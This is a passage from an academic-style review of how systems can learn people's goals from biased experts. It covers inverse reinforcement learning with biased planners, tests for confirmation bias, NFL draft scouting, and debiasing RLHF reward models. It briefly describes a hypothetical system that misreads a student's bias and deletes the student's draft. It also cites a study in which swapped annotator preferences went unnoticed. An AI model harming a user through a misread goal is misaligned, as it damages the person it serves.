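The researchers checked whether untested patients became ill. Among the small group of untested patients with the highest predicted risk, 15.6 percent had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when that risk is above 2 percent. The doctors seem to have overlooked the risk, rather than decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. Had they known about the danger, they would normally have ordered an electrocardiogram even for frail patients, because it is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who did not get one, 4.3 percent had a serious problem or died.

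Some shifts of hospital staff order more tests than others, and patients do not choose their shift, so the researchers also compared patients by the shift they arrived in. Across all patients, arriving during a shift that tested more made no clear difference to health. But high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year. This is the strongest evidence that failing to order the missing tests was a mistake, but it holds only if the shifts did not differ in other ways that affect these patients' health.

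The doctors' errors do not fit a single k-hat. The doctors gave too much weight to striking symptoms that people associate with heart attacks, especially chest pain, and neglected many weaker signs. The model that best predicted their decisions used 49 pieces of information, while the model that best predicted actual blockages used 224. A system learning from these doctors would need to give less weight than they did to chest pain and more to much of the rest. If it corrected only for overconfidence, it could leave the neglected patients no better off.

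### Making a choice fail

When no results are available, an observer can sometimes learn more by changing the outcomes people experience. Biechy and colleagues proved that watching actions alone can fail to reveal a biased user, and they propose a test in which the observer makes one option fail several times in a row and watches what the user chooses next. An unbiased user learns from the failures and switches, while a user with confirmation bias explains them away and keeps choosing the same option.

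Suppose a diner believes that her favourite restaurant serves good meals 83 percent of the time, as if she had eaten 5 good meals and 1 bad one there. The observer then arranges for her to get 16 bad meals in a row. If she is unbiased, her estimate falls to 23 percent (5 good meals out of 22), and other restaurants look better. If she remembers every bad meal as good, her estimate rises to 95 percent (21 out of 22), and she keeps going back.

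In Biechy and colleagues' simulations, 16 rounds of forced failure were enough to tell biased users from unbiased ones with about 95 percent accuracy, if both types were equally common. This version also forces the user to keep choosing the failing option. Another version lets users choose freely and interferes only when they pick that option. It took 27 rounds, but an unbiased user suffered about 10 failures instead of 16. Both results assume an extreme bias. At the start of the test, the biased user recognised fewer than 1 in 3,000 failures as failures. With some of the weaker simulated biases, 600 rounds were not enough.

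The observer may also learn nothing from the test. Suppose a diner dismisses half of her good meals as luck but always recognises a bad one. She sees forced failures the same way as an unbiased diner in a town with worse restaurants, so the two will keep behaving identically. Biechy and colleagues leave open which interventions would work for a diner with a fixed habit of excusing some bad meals.

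Persistence is not always a sign of bias, either. The test assumes both types of user start with the same beliefs. An unbiased diner who had already had 500 good meals and 100 bad ones would still expect a good meal 81 percent of the time after 16 more bad ones, and she would be right to persist. Experts often have this kind of experience, so the observer needs to know how much evidence they started with.

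Few real experts would tolerate such a test. Biechy and colleagues say that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people and destroy their trust, and that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. Nobody should arrange for a doctor's treatments to fail. Biechy and colleagues recommend low-stakes settings where people have agreed to take part and can verify the evidence that contradicts their beliefs. They have not tried the method on people.

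In a safer version, a researcher could, with a scout's consent, show him reports on past players with the names removed, ask for forecasts, and then reveal how each player turned out. The cases should be a random sample, because if the scout knew that the researcher had picked out the failures, he would have good reason not to learn from them.

### Which evidence to collect first

Checking existing records takes few resources and harms nobody, so it makes sense to start there and to interfere with people's outcomes only as a last resort.

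| Evidence, in order of use | What it identifies | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Results matched to earlier ratings | k, the trust the ratings deserve | Results are available for a fair sample of the options, chosen or not |
| Choices among items of known quality | w, the value of a point of quality | The expert values quality in the same way when it is uncertain |
| Prices for uncertain items, once w is known | k-hat, the trust the expert places in the ratings | Price depends only on w and the quality she expects |
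| Stated forecasts and ranges | k-hat again, and whether her ranges are too narrow | She acts on the beliefs she states |
| A search for choices that no cutoff can explain | Whether accurate beliefs could fit her choices at all | Some known facts affect her beliefs but not her values, and missing results have limits |
| Forced failures, with consent | Whether she explains away evidence against her beliefs | An unbiased person with the same starting beliefs would switch |

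## Correcting inverse reinforcement learning for biased experts

To correct ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for bias, a researcher has to replace its planner, which errs only at random, with a more realistic one. The researcher cannot infer both the planner and the goal from choices alone, so part of the planner has to come from another source, such as psychology or tasks with a known goal. Most work still skips this step. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes both IRL and its counterpart in economics as methods that assume people choose rationally.

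### Inferring a bias and a goal together

The most direct correction is to guess what form the bias takes, then infer its strength from the same choices as the goal. Evans and colleagues did this for false beliefs and for present bias, which is the habit of giving extra weight to rewards that are close at hand. In their model, a reward that is d steps away feels smaller than it is:

$$\text{felt value} = \frac{\text{value}}{1 + h\,d}$$

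The number h sets the strength of the bias. Suppose h is 1, and Alice values a meal at a vegetarian café at 10 and a doughnut at 6. When she sets out, the café is five steps away and feels worth 1.7, while a doughnut shop on the way is three steps away and feels worth 1.5, so she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut feels worth the full 6, while the café, now two steps away, feels worth only 3.3, so she goes in. Alice is naive because she did not foresee this. A sophisticated person with the same bias would have foreseen the temptation and taken a longer route around the shop.

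An observer who sees only the walk can work backwards:

1. List many possible people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which ones are open, a type (unbiased, naive or sophisticated), a value of h and a rationality parameter β. Give each a starting probability.
2. For each possible person, calculate what he or she would plan at every step, and so how probable the observed walk would be.
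3. Multiply that by the starting probability, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the people who prefer the café.

If θ (theta) stands for one possible person and a for the observed actions, the second and third steps are Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(a \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Alice's walk is informative because few goals explain it. Someone who only wanted a doughnut would have gone to a branch closer to the start. If Alice knows the town, she is either very erratic or naive and somewhat fonder of the café. If she may not know the town, she might have wanted a doughnut all along and not realised that the closer branch was open. The method gives each of these explanations a probability.

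Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to check against, so they compared the results with human judgement. They told 120 people that the walker knew the town and had favoured the café before, and these people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of the walks. In a second experiment, 71 people who were not given that background wrote their own explanations. The three kinds they gave most often were also the three that the method scored highest.

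The last comparison is weaker. After seeing two visits to the doughnut shop and one to the café, 54 percent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café, close to the method's probability of 59 percent. But the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Human judgement is also a poor standard for overconfidence, because the people judging a scout may trust scouting reports as much as he does.

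Joint inference would not identify w and k-hat in the scouting model, because many pairs of values fit the expert's offers equally well. Alice's bias is detectable because she takes a route that hardly any goal would explain, whereas an expert's offer looks the same whether it comes from overconfidence or eagerness.

### Putting overconfidence into the planning equation

Present bias changes how people weigh rewards, but overconfidence changes what they expect to happen. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, represented several biases as changes to the Bellman equation, the standard equation for planning ahead:

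$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,\big]$$

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the planner considers every situation s′ that might follow, weighted by its probability P. It multiplies the value of s′ by γ (gamma), a number below one that makes later rewards count less, and adds the immediate reward r. It then takes the best action.

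An optimist has the right equation but the wrong probabilities, because good outcomes seem more likely than they are:

$$P_\omega(s' \mid s,a) \propto P(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\big(\omega\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)$$

At ω (omega) = 0 the beliefs are accurate, and they grow rosier as ω rises. Illusion of control, the belief that one can control chance events, takes a different form:

$$P_n(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)^n}{\sum_{s''} P(s'' \mid s,a)^n}$$

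At n = 1 the beliefs are accurate. When n is larger, the most likely outcome seems more certain than it is, whether it is good or bad.

Optimism and illusion of control can push a bid in opposite directions. Suppose a prospect has a 20 percent chance of becoming a star worth 2 and is otherwise worth nothing. An optimist with an ω of 1 puts the chance of a star at 65 percent and would bid too much. A manager whose only bias is illusion of control, with an n of 2, puts it at 6 percent and would bid too little.

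Optimism is therefore the better fit for overpaying. When ω is small, the optimist's average forecast for an outcome Y is roughly

$$E_\omega[Y] \approx E[Y] + \omega\,\text{Var}(Y)$$

so he overrates a prospect in proportion to the variance of the possible outcomes. Brill and Wyner found the widest spread at the top of the draft, where an optimist would overpay most. Unfortunately, a manager who judges the odds correctly but enjoys a gamble would also pay extra in proportion to the variance.

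Neither equation quite describes a scout who trusts his reports too much. He overrates players with good reports and underrates players with bad ones, while an optimist overrates both. One would model the scout with a planner that uses k-hat instead of k to turn a report into a forecast.

Once the equation includes the bias, inference works as before. The researcher solves the biased equation for every candidate reward function, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each, and applies Bayes' rule.

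### Why a known bias can help

Chan and colleagues found that some biased experts reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational expert does, provided the observer knows the bias.

In one simulation, an agent walks on ice near a hole, with two prizes within reach. It slips sideways on 20 percent of its moves, and falling in carries a large penalty. From some squares, a rational agent backs away from the hole whichever prize it values more, so an observer can't tell from the move which prize it prefers. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the prize it prefers.

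Random mistakes can help for a similar reason. A driver who sometimes takes the worse road by mistake reveals how strongly she prefers the better one, whereas perfect choices would reveal only which one she prefers.

Chan and colleagues measure this effect with mutual information, the amount by which seeing the behaviour reduces uncertainty about the goal:

$$I(\theta; \pi) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid \pi)$$

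In a driving simulation with four equally likely goals, the initial uncertainty about a driver's goal, measured as entropy, is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead reduced this by only 0.004, because he merged into traffic in much the same way whatever his goal. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead reduced it by 0.70, about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question, because he went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed.

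Another experiment tested biases in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. With enough data, all but one kind of bias had some strength at which the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a rational one. The observer learned most from optimism. Illusion of control ranked second, but with n set to 0.1, which describes an agent that thinks almost every possible outcome is equally likely. Such an agent is the opposite of overconfident, so this result does not show that overconfident experts are easier to learn from.

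All of these agents were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers cannot observe a real person's true reward function, and that inferring it from behaviour would require them to assume the biases under study.

### When the assumed bias is wrong

The benefit depends on the observer assuming the right bias. When Chan and colleagues treated agents with other biases as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred goals were often worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities. For example, a short-sighted agent takes a small prize nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach a large one. An observer who assumes the agent considered both prizes concludes that the small one is worth nearly as much as the large one.

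Allowing for the wrong bias also does harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still finishes late, having underestimated the work. A system that attributed the student's late nights to present bias might infer that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

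An approximate correction can still be worth making. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. The same holds in the scouting model, where the expert's true w is 2. A system that assumes she is calibrated infers 4, while one that assumes a k-hat of 0.4 when the true k is 0.5 infers 2.5. But if a second expert makes the same offers and is calibrated, her w is 4, and the same correction would understate it by more than a third.

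### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn the expert's biases without anyone having to specify them in advance. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the expert will do. Its layers imitate the repeated calculations of the Bellman equation, but it can learn to make the same errors as the expert.

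This needs assumptions too, because any goal could fit any behaviour if there were no limits on how the expert might plan. Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that the expert plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also tried two further assumptions, each with its own algorithm.

If the researcher knows the expert's goal in some tasks, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Train the network on those tasks until it predicts the expert's behaviour from the known rewards.
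2. Freeze the network. In each remaining task, adjust the reward function until the predicted behaviour matches what the expert did.

If the researcher knows none of the goals but believes that the expert is close to rational, there are three:

1. Simulate a perfect planner on invented tasks and train the network to imitate it.
2. Use this network to make a first estimate of the expert's rewards.
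3. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the expert's behaviour.

They tested both algorithms on 12 kinds of simulated expert in mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Each test used 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm had the true rewards for 7,000 of them. The overconfident expert overestimated the probability of its most likely next position, so it took shortcuts beside penalty squares and sometimes slipped into them. The table gives the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a percentage of the most it could earn.

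| Approach | Average of 12 experts | Overconfident expert | Overconfident expert with random slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the expert is perfectly rational | 67.0 | 87.5 | 7.0 |
| Assume the expert is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 | 70.7 | 84.1 |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5 | 82.1 | 79.2 |
| Start from a rational planner, then adjust | 86.4 | 86.7 | 86.3 |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming one, but the advantage was smaller for overconfident experts. Learning from known goals did worse than the better of the two fixed assumptions in both columns. Starting from a rational planner came close to the better assumption or slightly beat it.

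The maze is also an easy test of overconfidence. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming the expert is rational works well there because even an expert who takes a reckless route to the best square shows where it is. In the draft, the managers may be wrong about which picks are best, so their choices may point to the wrong ones.

A version of the second algorithm that skipped the rational starting point predicted the overconfident expert's moves in new mazes with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the full version. But pursuing the goals it inferred earned less than 3 percent of the possible reward. A developer who judged a learned planner by how well it predicted trades could therefore choose the version that had learned the goals worst.

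Shah and colleagues concluded that the gains from learning the planner were smaller than the losses from using a neural network to plan. For a perfectly rational expert, an exact planner recovered goals worth 98 percent of the possible reward, compared with 87 percent for the network trained on known goals.

*Supervised Reward Inference* has since removed much of that loss by leaving out the planner. One network condenses several demonstrations into a summary of the task. A second takes the summary and any situation, and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both to reduce the squared error on situations with known rewards, which need not appear in the demonstrations:

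$$\min_{f,\,g}\; E\Big[\big(g(s, f(\text{demonstrations})) - R(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here f is the first network, g is the second, and R(s) is the true reward in situation s. The approach scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' test and worked on robot-arm tasks with very poor demonstrations. With unlimited data, it provably makes the best inference that the demonstrations allow.

That guarantee holds only if the later demonstrations come from the same kinds of people and tasks as the training examples. The training examples also need known rewards. To label general managers' past trades with the managers' true goals, researchers would already have to know those goals, which the system is supposed to find.

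### Inferring what the expert believes

A researcher can know a person's rewards by setting the goal. If someone agrees to land a spacecraft in a video game and keeps crashing, the researcher can assume she didn't mean to crash and infer from her mistakes what she believes about the controls.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it:

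1. Watch the person do several tasks with known goals.
2. Search for one set of beliefs, T, about what each action does, under which the person's actions in all the tasks would have been sensible.
3. Watch the person do a task with an unknown goal. Run ordinary IRL, but have the planner use T instead of the true effects of each action.

For the second step, the value of action a in task i is

$$Q_i(s,a) = E_{s' \sim T}\big[\,R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\,\big]$$

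This is the calculation inside the Bellman equation, except that the next state s′ is drawn according to the person's beliefs. The researcher knows the rewards R_i, which differ between tasks, while T is the same in every task. The algorithm searches for the T that makes the observed actions most probable under the Boltzmann formula.

With only one task, this can fail badly. If a person believed that every button led straight to the target, she could press any of them, so that belief would explain everything she did. She couldn't hold the same belief about targets in different places, so Reddy and colleagues used many tasks. In some tests, they also assumed that people's beliefs were not too far from reality.

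In one simulation, the user had the direction buttons mixed up. Ordinary IRL failed to learn the user's goals, but IRL with the inferred beliefs recovered them accurately. Estimating beliefs and goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Using this finding, the software worked out where the player expected each button press to send the craft, then fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

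This is good evidence that inferred beliefs can be useful, but the help also slowed the craft by 30 percent, which might have made landing easier by itself. The players' goal was known throughout, and Reddy and colleagues tested the third step, inferring unknown goals, only on simulated users.

Experts can also go wrong by overlooking things, as the emergency doctors did with many weak signs of heart trouble. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to attention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. They infer from a driver's actions which objects on the road the driver tends to notice. They tested the method in real traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but the drivers were simulated.

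### Fixing the values to measure the bias

A researcher who is willing to say what an expert ought to value can fix those values in advance and infer the expert's biases instead. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes this approach. One bias it measures, called optimism, makes a medical test seem more informative than it is. Of all the biases in these methods, optimism is the closest to a scout's excess trust in reports.

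Suppose half of a doctor's patients have a disease and each test is right 70 percent of the time. After two positive results, the chance of disease is 84 percent, and after three it is 93 percent. A careful doctor waits for a third positive result. A second doctor thinks the tests are right 80 percent of the time, so after two positives he believes the chance is 94 percent and makes the diagnosis. A third doctor knows how accurate the tests are but is content with 84 percent, so she also stops after two.

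Jarrett and colleagues simulated a similar pair of hasty doctors, one who overreacted to tests and one who needed too little evidence. Under the correct values, a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times as bad as a right one was good. Ordinary IRL estimated this ratio as 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, which made both appear to care too little about mistakes and did not distinguish between them. With the ratio fixed at 3.6, the new method could distinguish the two biases using data from 1,000 simulated patients.

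The method tries different strengths of each bias. For each combination, it calculates how a doctor with those biases and the stated values would read the tests and act. It favours the combinations that make the real decisions most probable.

Jarrett and colleagues also applied their method to practising clinicians' decisions about when to order brain scans, using records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. On a scale where zero is unbiased, the clinicians' estimated optimism was 0.26 overall, but below 0.002 for female patients, patients over 75 and patients with a genetic risk factor. Jarrett and colleagues note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

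The records contain no separate measure of what the clinicians believed, so nobody can check these estimates. They also depend on the assumed values, which are −1 for a scan and 2.5 for reaching 90 percent certainty. If clinicians think scans burden older patients more, the method will count this difference in values as a difference in bias. The same problem would arise in the draft, where a researcher who assumed the goal was surplus value would conclude that every manager who sensibly wanted a star was overconfident.

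### Experts who are still learning

All of these methods treat the expert's bias as constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who starts out wrong and improves, such as a person still finding out which films she likes.

In one version, she follows the Boltzmann formula but uses her current estimate of each option's reward. The observer counts how often she picks each option and converts the frequencies into rewards, as in the example of the two roads. Early choices mislead the observer, but they matter less as better-informed ones accumulate. For this to work, her errors must shrink fast enough:

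$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{R}_t - R^* \rVert_\infty \leq f(T)$$

Here R̂_t is her estimate at the time of choice t, and R* is the true reward. The double bars denote her largest error on any option. The total after T choices must stay below f(T), which must grow more slowly than T.

If f(T) is the square root of T, her errors add up to at most 100 after 10,000 choices, or 0.01 per choice on average, and the average keeps falling. The guarantee does not cover the driver who believes that an 18-minute road takes 22 minutes and never looks at the clock, because his error is 4 minutes every morning. After 10,000 mornings his errors total 40,000 minutes, and the average is still 4.

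The other version assumes less about how she chooses, requiring only that her average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can then learn which option is best, but generally cannot learn how much better it is. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it, or may like everything on the menu equally. A system that trades draft picks needs to know how much better one pick is than another. A manager who overpays by a similar amount in every trade also does not meet this requirement, because his average loss never shrinks.

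NFL managers may fall between this driver and a steady learner, since Massey and Thaler thought that teams were slowly correcting how they valued draft picks. But the theorems assume a learner who sees the reward from each choice before making the next. A manager waits years to find out how good a player is, and may lose his job first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with more human limitations to future work.

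### A method for the draft

Reddy and colleagues' approach suits the draft best, because researchers can use it to measure how much a manager trusts scouting reports without first deciding whether he wants star players or surplus value. They would need tasks in which the manager's goal is known, which a mock draft could provide.

A researcher could give the manager old scouting reports with the names removed and tell him exactly how the exercise will be scored. Suppose he earns 3 points for each point of quality a player later showed, and says he would give up at most 1.5 points for each point in the report. His k-hat is then 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. If he gives up 1.0 per point of report in the real draft, his w is 1.0 / 0.5 = 2.

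The exercise should use several scoring rules, for the same reason Reddy and colleagues used several tasks. One rule might reward average quality and another only superstars. If a single k-hat explains the manager's bids under both rules, it probably describes how he reads reports; otherwise, the model of his beliefs is too simple.

The researcher could then hold those beliefs fixed and infer from real trades how much more the manager values a star than a good player. If his exaggerated forecasts fully explain why he gives up so much in those trades, the researcher need not suppose that he wants stars above all. If they explain only part of it, the rest would support Brill and Wyner's explanation, or one of the others, such as fear for his job.

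This would require data that isn't public. The researcher would need each team's written ratings from before the draft, since the public sees only the order of the picks. Offers that managers turned down would help as much as the trades they made, because together they show the limit of what a manager would accept. The mock draft would need reports on enough past players, with all the players' results on the same scale.

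Real trades are also scarce. The 32 teams make a little over 20 a year, so each team takes part in only one or two. Shah and colleagues trained a neural planner on 8,000 demonstrations. The draft has far fewer, so it makes more sense to estimate a few numbers, such as k-hat and the value of a star. Pooling trades from different managers would help less than it seems, because many of them follow The Chart. The researcher could instead ask each manager privately, before the draft, for the lowest offer he would accept for his pick.

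The weakest assumption is that a manager reads reports the same way in a mock draft as he does when his job is at stake. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, since people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks. To check it, the researcher could record the manager's forecasts for real prospects just before the actual draft and estimate k-hat from those too. If the mock draft gives 0.5 and the forecasts give 0.8, the inferred w could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2, and the system should keep that whole range.

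## Correcting reward models trained on expert comparisons

Experts can also teach a system the wrong goal when they compare answers. Suppose the patient who asked about chest pain almost certainly has a strained muscle. Advising an appointment next week is then better than advising an ambulance, but three in four doctors read too much into the pain and choose the ambulance answer.

Let g be the ambulance answer's score minus the appointment answer's score. At β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a doctor a probability σ(g) of choosing the ambulance, where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). Training looks for the g that makes the doctors' labels most probable, which means minimising

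$$L(g) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\ln \sigma(g) - \tfrac{1}{4}\ln \sigma(-g)$$

The minimum is at g = ln 3, or about 1.10, where σ(g) = 3/4. The 95 percent confidence interval for g runs from about 0.65 to 1.55 with 100 labels and from 1.094 to 1.103 with a million, so the extra labels only increase the system's confidence that the ambulance is better.

Lowering β for every label doesn't help either. The gap becomes ln 3 divided by β, so at β = 0.1 it grows to about 11, still in favour of the ambulance.

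Real labels seem to contain errors that lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found this in two datasets for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model against a reward model. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. A developer might not notice such errors. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice that someone had swapped their preferences, and reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change in the usual measures of quality.

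### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced that choice. The label's β is then

$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(c\,(\tau - D_i)\big)$$

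Here τ (tau) is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and c sets how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, τ was 0.40 and c was 30. A label with a D of 0.2 keeps almost its full weight, while one with a D of 0.47 gets a β of about 0.1. The reward model then minimises the usual loss with these values in place:

$$-\sum_i \ln \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[\,r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\,]\big)$$

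In the chest pain example, suppose the judge gives the three ambulance labels a β of 0.1 and the appointment label a β of 1. For every four labels, the loss is

$$L(g) = -3\ln \sigma(0.1\,g) - \ln \sigma(-g)$$

This is lowest when g is about −1.64, so g changes sign and the appointment answer scores higher. With three mistaken labels to every correct one, g changes sign whenever the mistaken labels' β is below one third.

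Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. The BRU dataset has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including overconfidence. The CogBias dataset has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, of which the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to one unbiased and one biased answer, then simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased one. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. On CogBias, the language model chose the unbiased answer this often:

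| Labels favouring the biased answer | With β fixed at 1 | With a separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47.9 percent | 82.7 percent |
| 3 in 4 | 1.8 percent | 67.6 percent |
| 5 in 6 | 1.8 percent | 53.5 percent |

Before any of this training, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time. The middle row also shows how RLHF can magnify a shared mistake. A quarter of the labels were correct, but the language model trained on them in the ordinary way was correct less than 2 percent of the time, because it learned to give whichever answer scored higher.

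On BRU, the method raised accuracy from about 10 percent to 49.2 percent. That test used only 21 questions, fewer than three per bias, so it provides little evidence about overconfidence in particular.

It matters that the judge assesses the annotator's choice and not just the question, because a correct answer to a question that many people get wrong is an especially useful label. In the Linda problem, for example, people hear about a politically active philosophy graduate, and many decide that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Basing β only on how likely the question was to provoke bias gave 9.4 percent accuracy on BRU, no better than a fixed β. Basing it only on the choice gave 54.6 percent.

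### What the judge has to know

All this assumes that the judge is accurate. On CogBias, the judge identified the more biased answer in over 85 percent of cases for 21 types of bias, and the language model's accuracy on each of these was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For four other types, the judge was right in less than 55 percent of cases, and the model's accuracy was at most one point higher.

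In the chest pain example, if the judge wrongly treats the correct label as suspect and the three mistaken ones as reliable, g rises from 1.10 to about 3.9. If it misjudges one label in five at random, g is close to zero and the reward model learns almost nothing about which answer is better.

Horter and colleagues are more optimistic about weak judges. They added noise to the judge's estimates until the judge was only 57 percent accurate, and found that the changes in β still did more good than harm on average. But they only recalculated β and did not train new models with the noisier judge.

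The judge also supplies the normative assumption, because it decides whether choosing the ambulance is a mistake. The doctors might have good reason to think that a missed heart attack is far worse than a wasted trip. The test questions avoid this difficulty because the researchers already had an answer to treat as correct. They also used 20 such answers for each type of bias in CogBias to find where the judge tended to get things backwards, and reversed its scores there. This correction requires known answers, and nobody has them for how cautious a doctor should be.

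Lowering β discards labels without correcting them, even with a perfect judge. If all four doctors choose the ambulance, no positive β will make the appointment score higher than the ambulance. The same problem arises with an expert who overrates every scouting report.

Suppose she must choose between a prospect with a report of 40 and a veteran known to be 15 points better than average. Her k-hat is 0.5, so she expects the prospect to be 20 points better than average and chooses him. The true k is 0.25, so she should expect only 10. A judge could flag her choice as biased and give it little weight. But a system given her k-hat could learn from the choice that she wants quality, and then pick the veteran for her.

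### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, try to keep the information in such choices by representing beliefs separately in the formula. They study people who compare partial trajectories, which are short recordings of behaviour that stop before the final outcome. To choose between two recordings, a person has to predict what would happen next, and may predict it wrongly.

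In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. To put numbers on it, suppose the robot is in the second cell of a row of seven and the treasure is in the seventh. Reaching the treasure gives a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 1 from the total. In recording A, the robot takes one step left, to the end of the row. In recording B, it takes two steps right.

Ann knows there is a wall at the left end. Ben wrongly believes that a robot leaving the row on the left reappears on the right, at the treasure. They have the same goal, but Ann prefers B and Ben prefers A.

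Marklund and Van Roy compare three ways of scoring a recording:

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)$$

$$\text{cumulative advantage} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[\,Q_*(s_t,a_t) - V_*(s_t)\,\big]$$

$$\text{bootstrapped return} = \text{partial return} + V(s_T)$$

The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the recording. The cumulative advantage adds up how much worse each action was than the best one available, so it is zero when every action was the best one. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus V(s_T), the reward the person expects the robot to earn after the recording ends.

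| Score | Ann: A | Ann: B | Ben: A | Ben: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The partial return favours A for both people, so a system that uses it can explain Ann's choice only as a liking for steps to the right for their own sake. The other two scores predict both people's choices but lead to different conclusions about Ben. With cumulative advantage, a system whose model includes the wall treats Ben as knowing about it too. The system therefore infers that reaching the left end is highly rewarding for him, and it would send the robot into the wall. With the bootstrapped return, the system can attribute his choice to a mistaken V and still learn that he wants the treasure.

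To separate r from V, the system can use pairs of recordings that end in the same place. Ben's expectations are then the same for both, so they cancel out. If he prefers a two-step route to a four-step route to the same cell, he dislikes extra steps, whatever he believes about the wall.

Marklund and Van Roy prove an alignment theorem that makes this precise. It has two conditions:

1. Some reward function ranks complete, endless futures in the same order as the person does.
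2. The person prefers one recording to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. She imagines every future using the same beliefs about how the robot acts and how the world works. Under those beliefs, where the robot starts has no effect on how often it visits each place in the long run.

If both conditions hold, some pair of r and V explains all her choices between recordings, and the r in any such pair ranks complete futures as she does. This holds even if her beliefs are false. But the system must learn her preference between every pair of recordings, which could take unlimited data.

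Another test used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through the walls and come out on the other side. The system recovered nearly the same reward function from both, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 choices. It learned faster when both recordings in a pair ended in the same place.

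The method works only if people choose roughly as the bootstrapped return assumes. If they choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs, none of the three models reliably recovers their goals. People must also be able to tell from a recording whether it serves their goals.

A doctor who compares two chatbot answers about chest pain doesn't see what happens to the patient, so her choice depends almost entirely on her forecast. That is a serious obstacle to learning her values from it. A developer could instead show her two complete cases in which the patient turned out to have a strained muscle. In one, the patient spent a night in hospital, and in the other, the patient only had an appointment. Her choice would then show how much she minds an unnecessary night in hospital, and it wouldn't depend on how well she judges chest pain.

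### When experts misjudge the system they are training

An expert may also be wrong about how well the system will carry out what she teaches it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but an unreliable driver should take the longer one.

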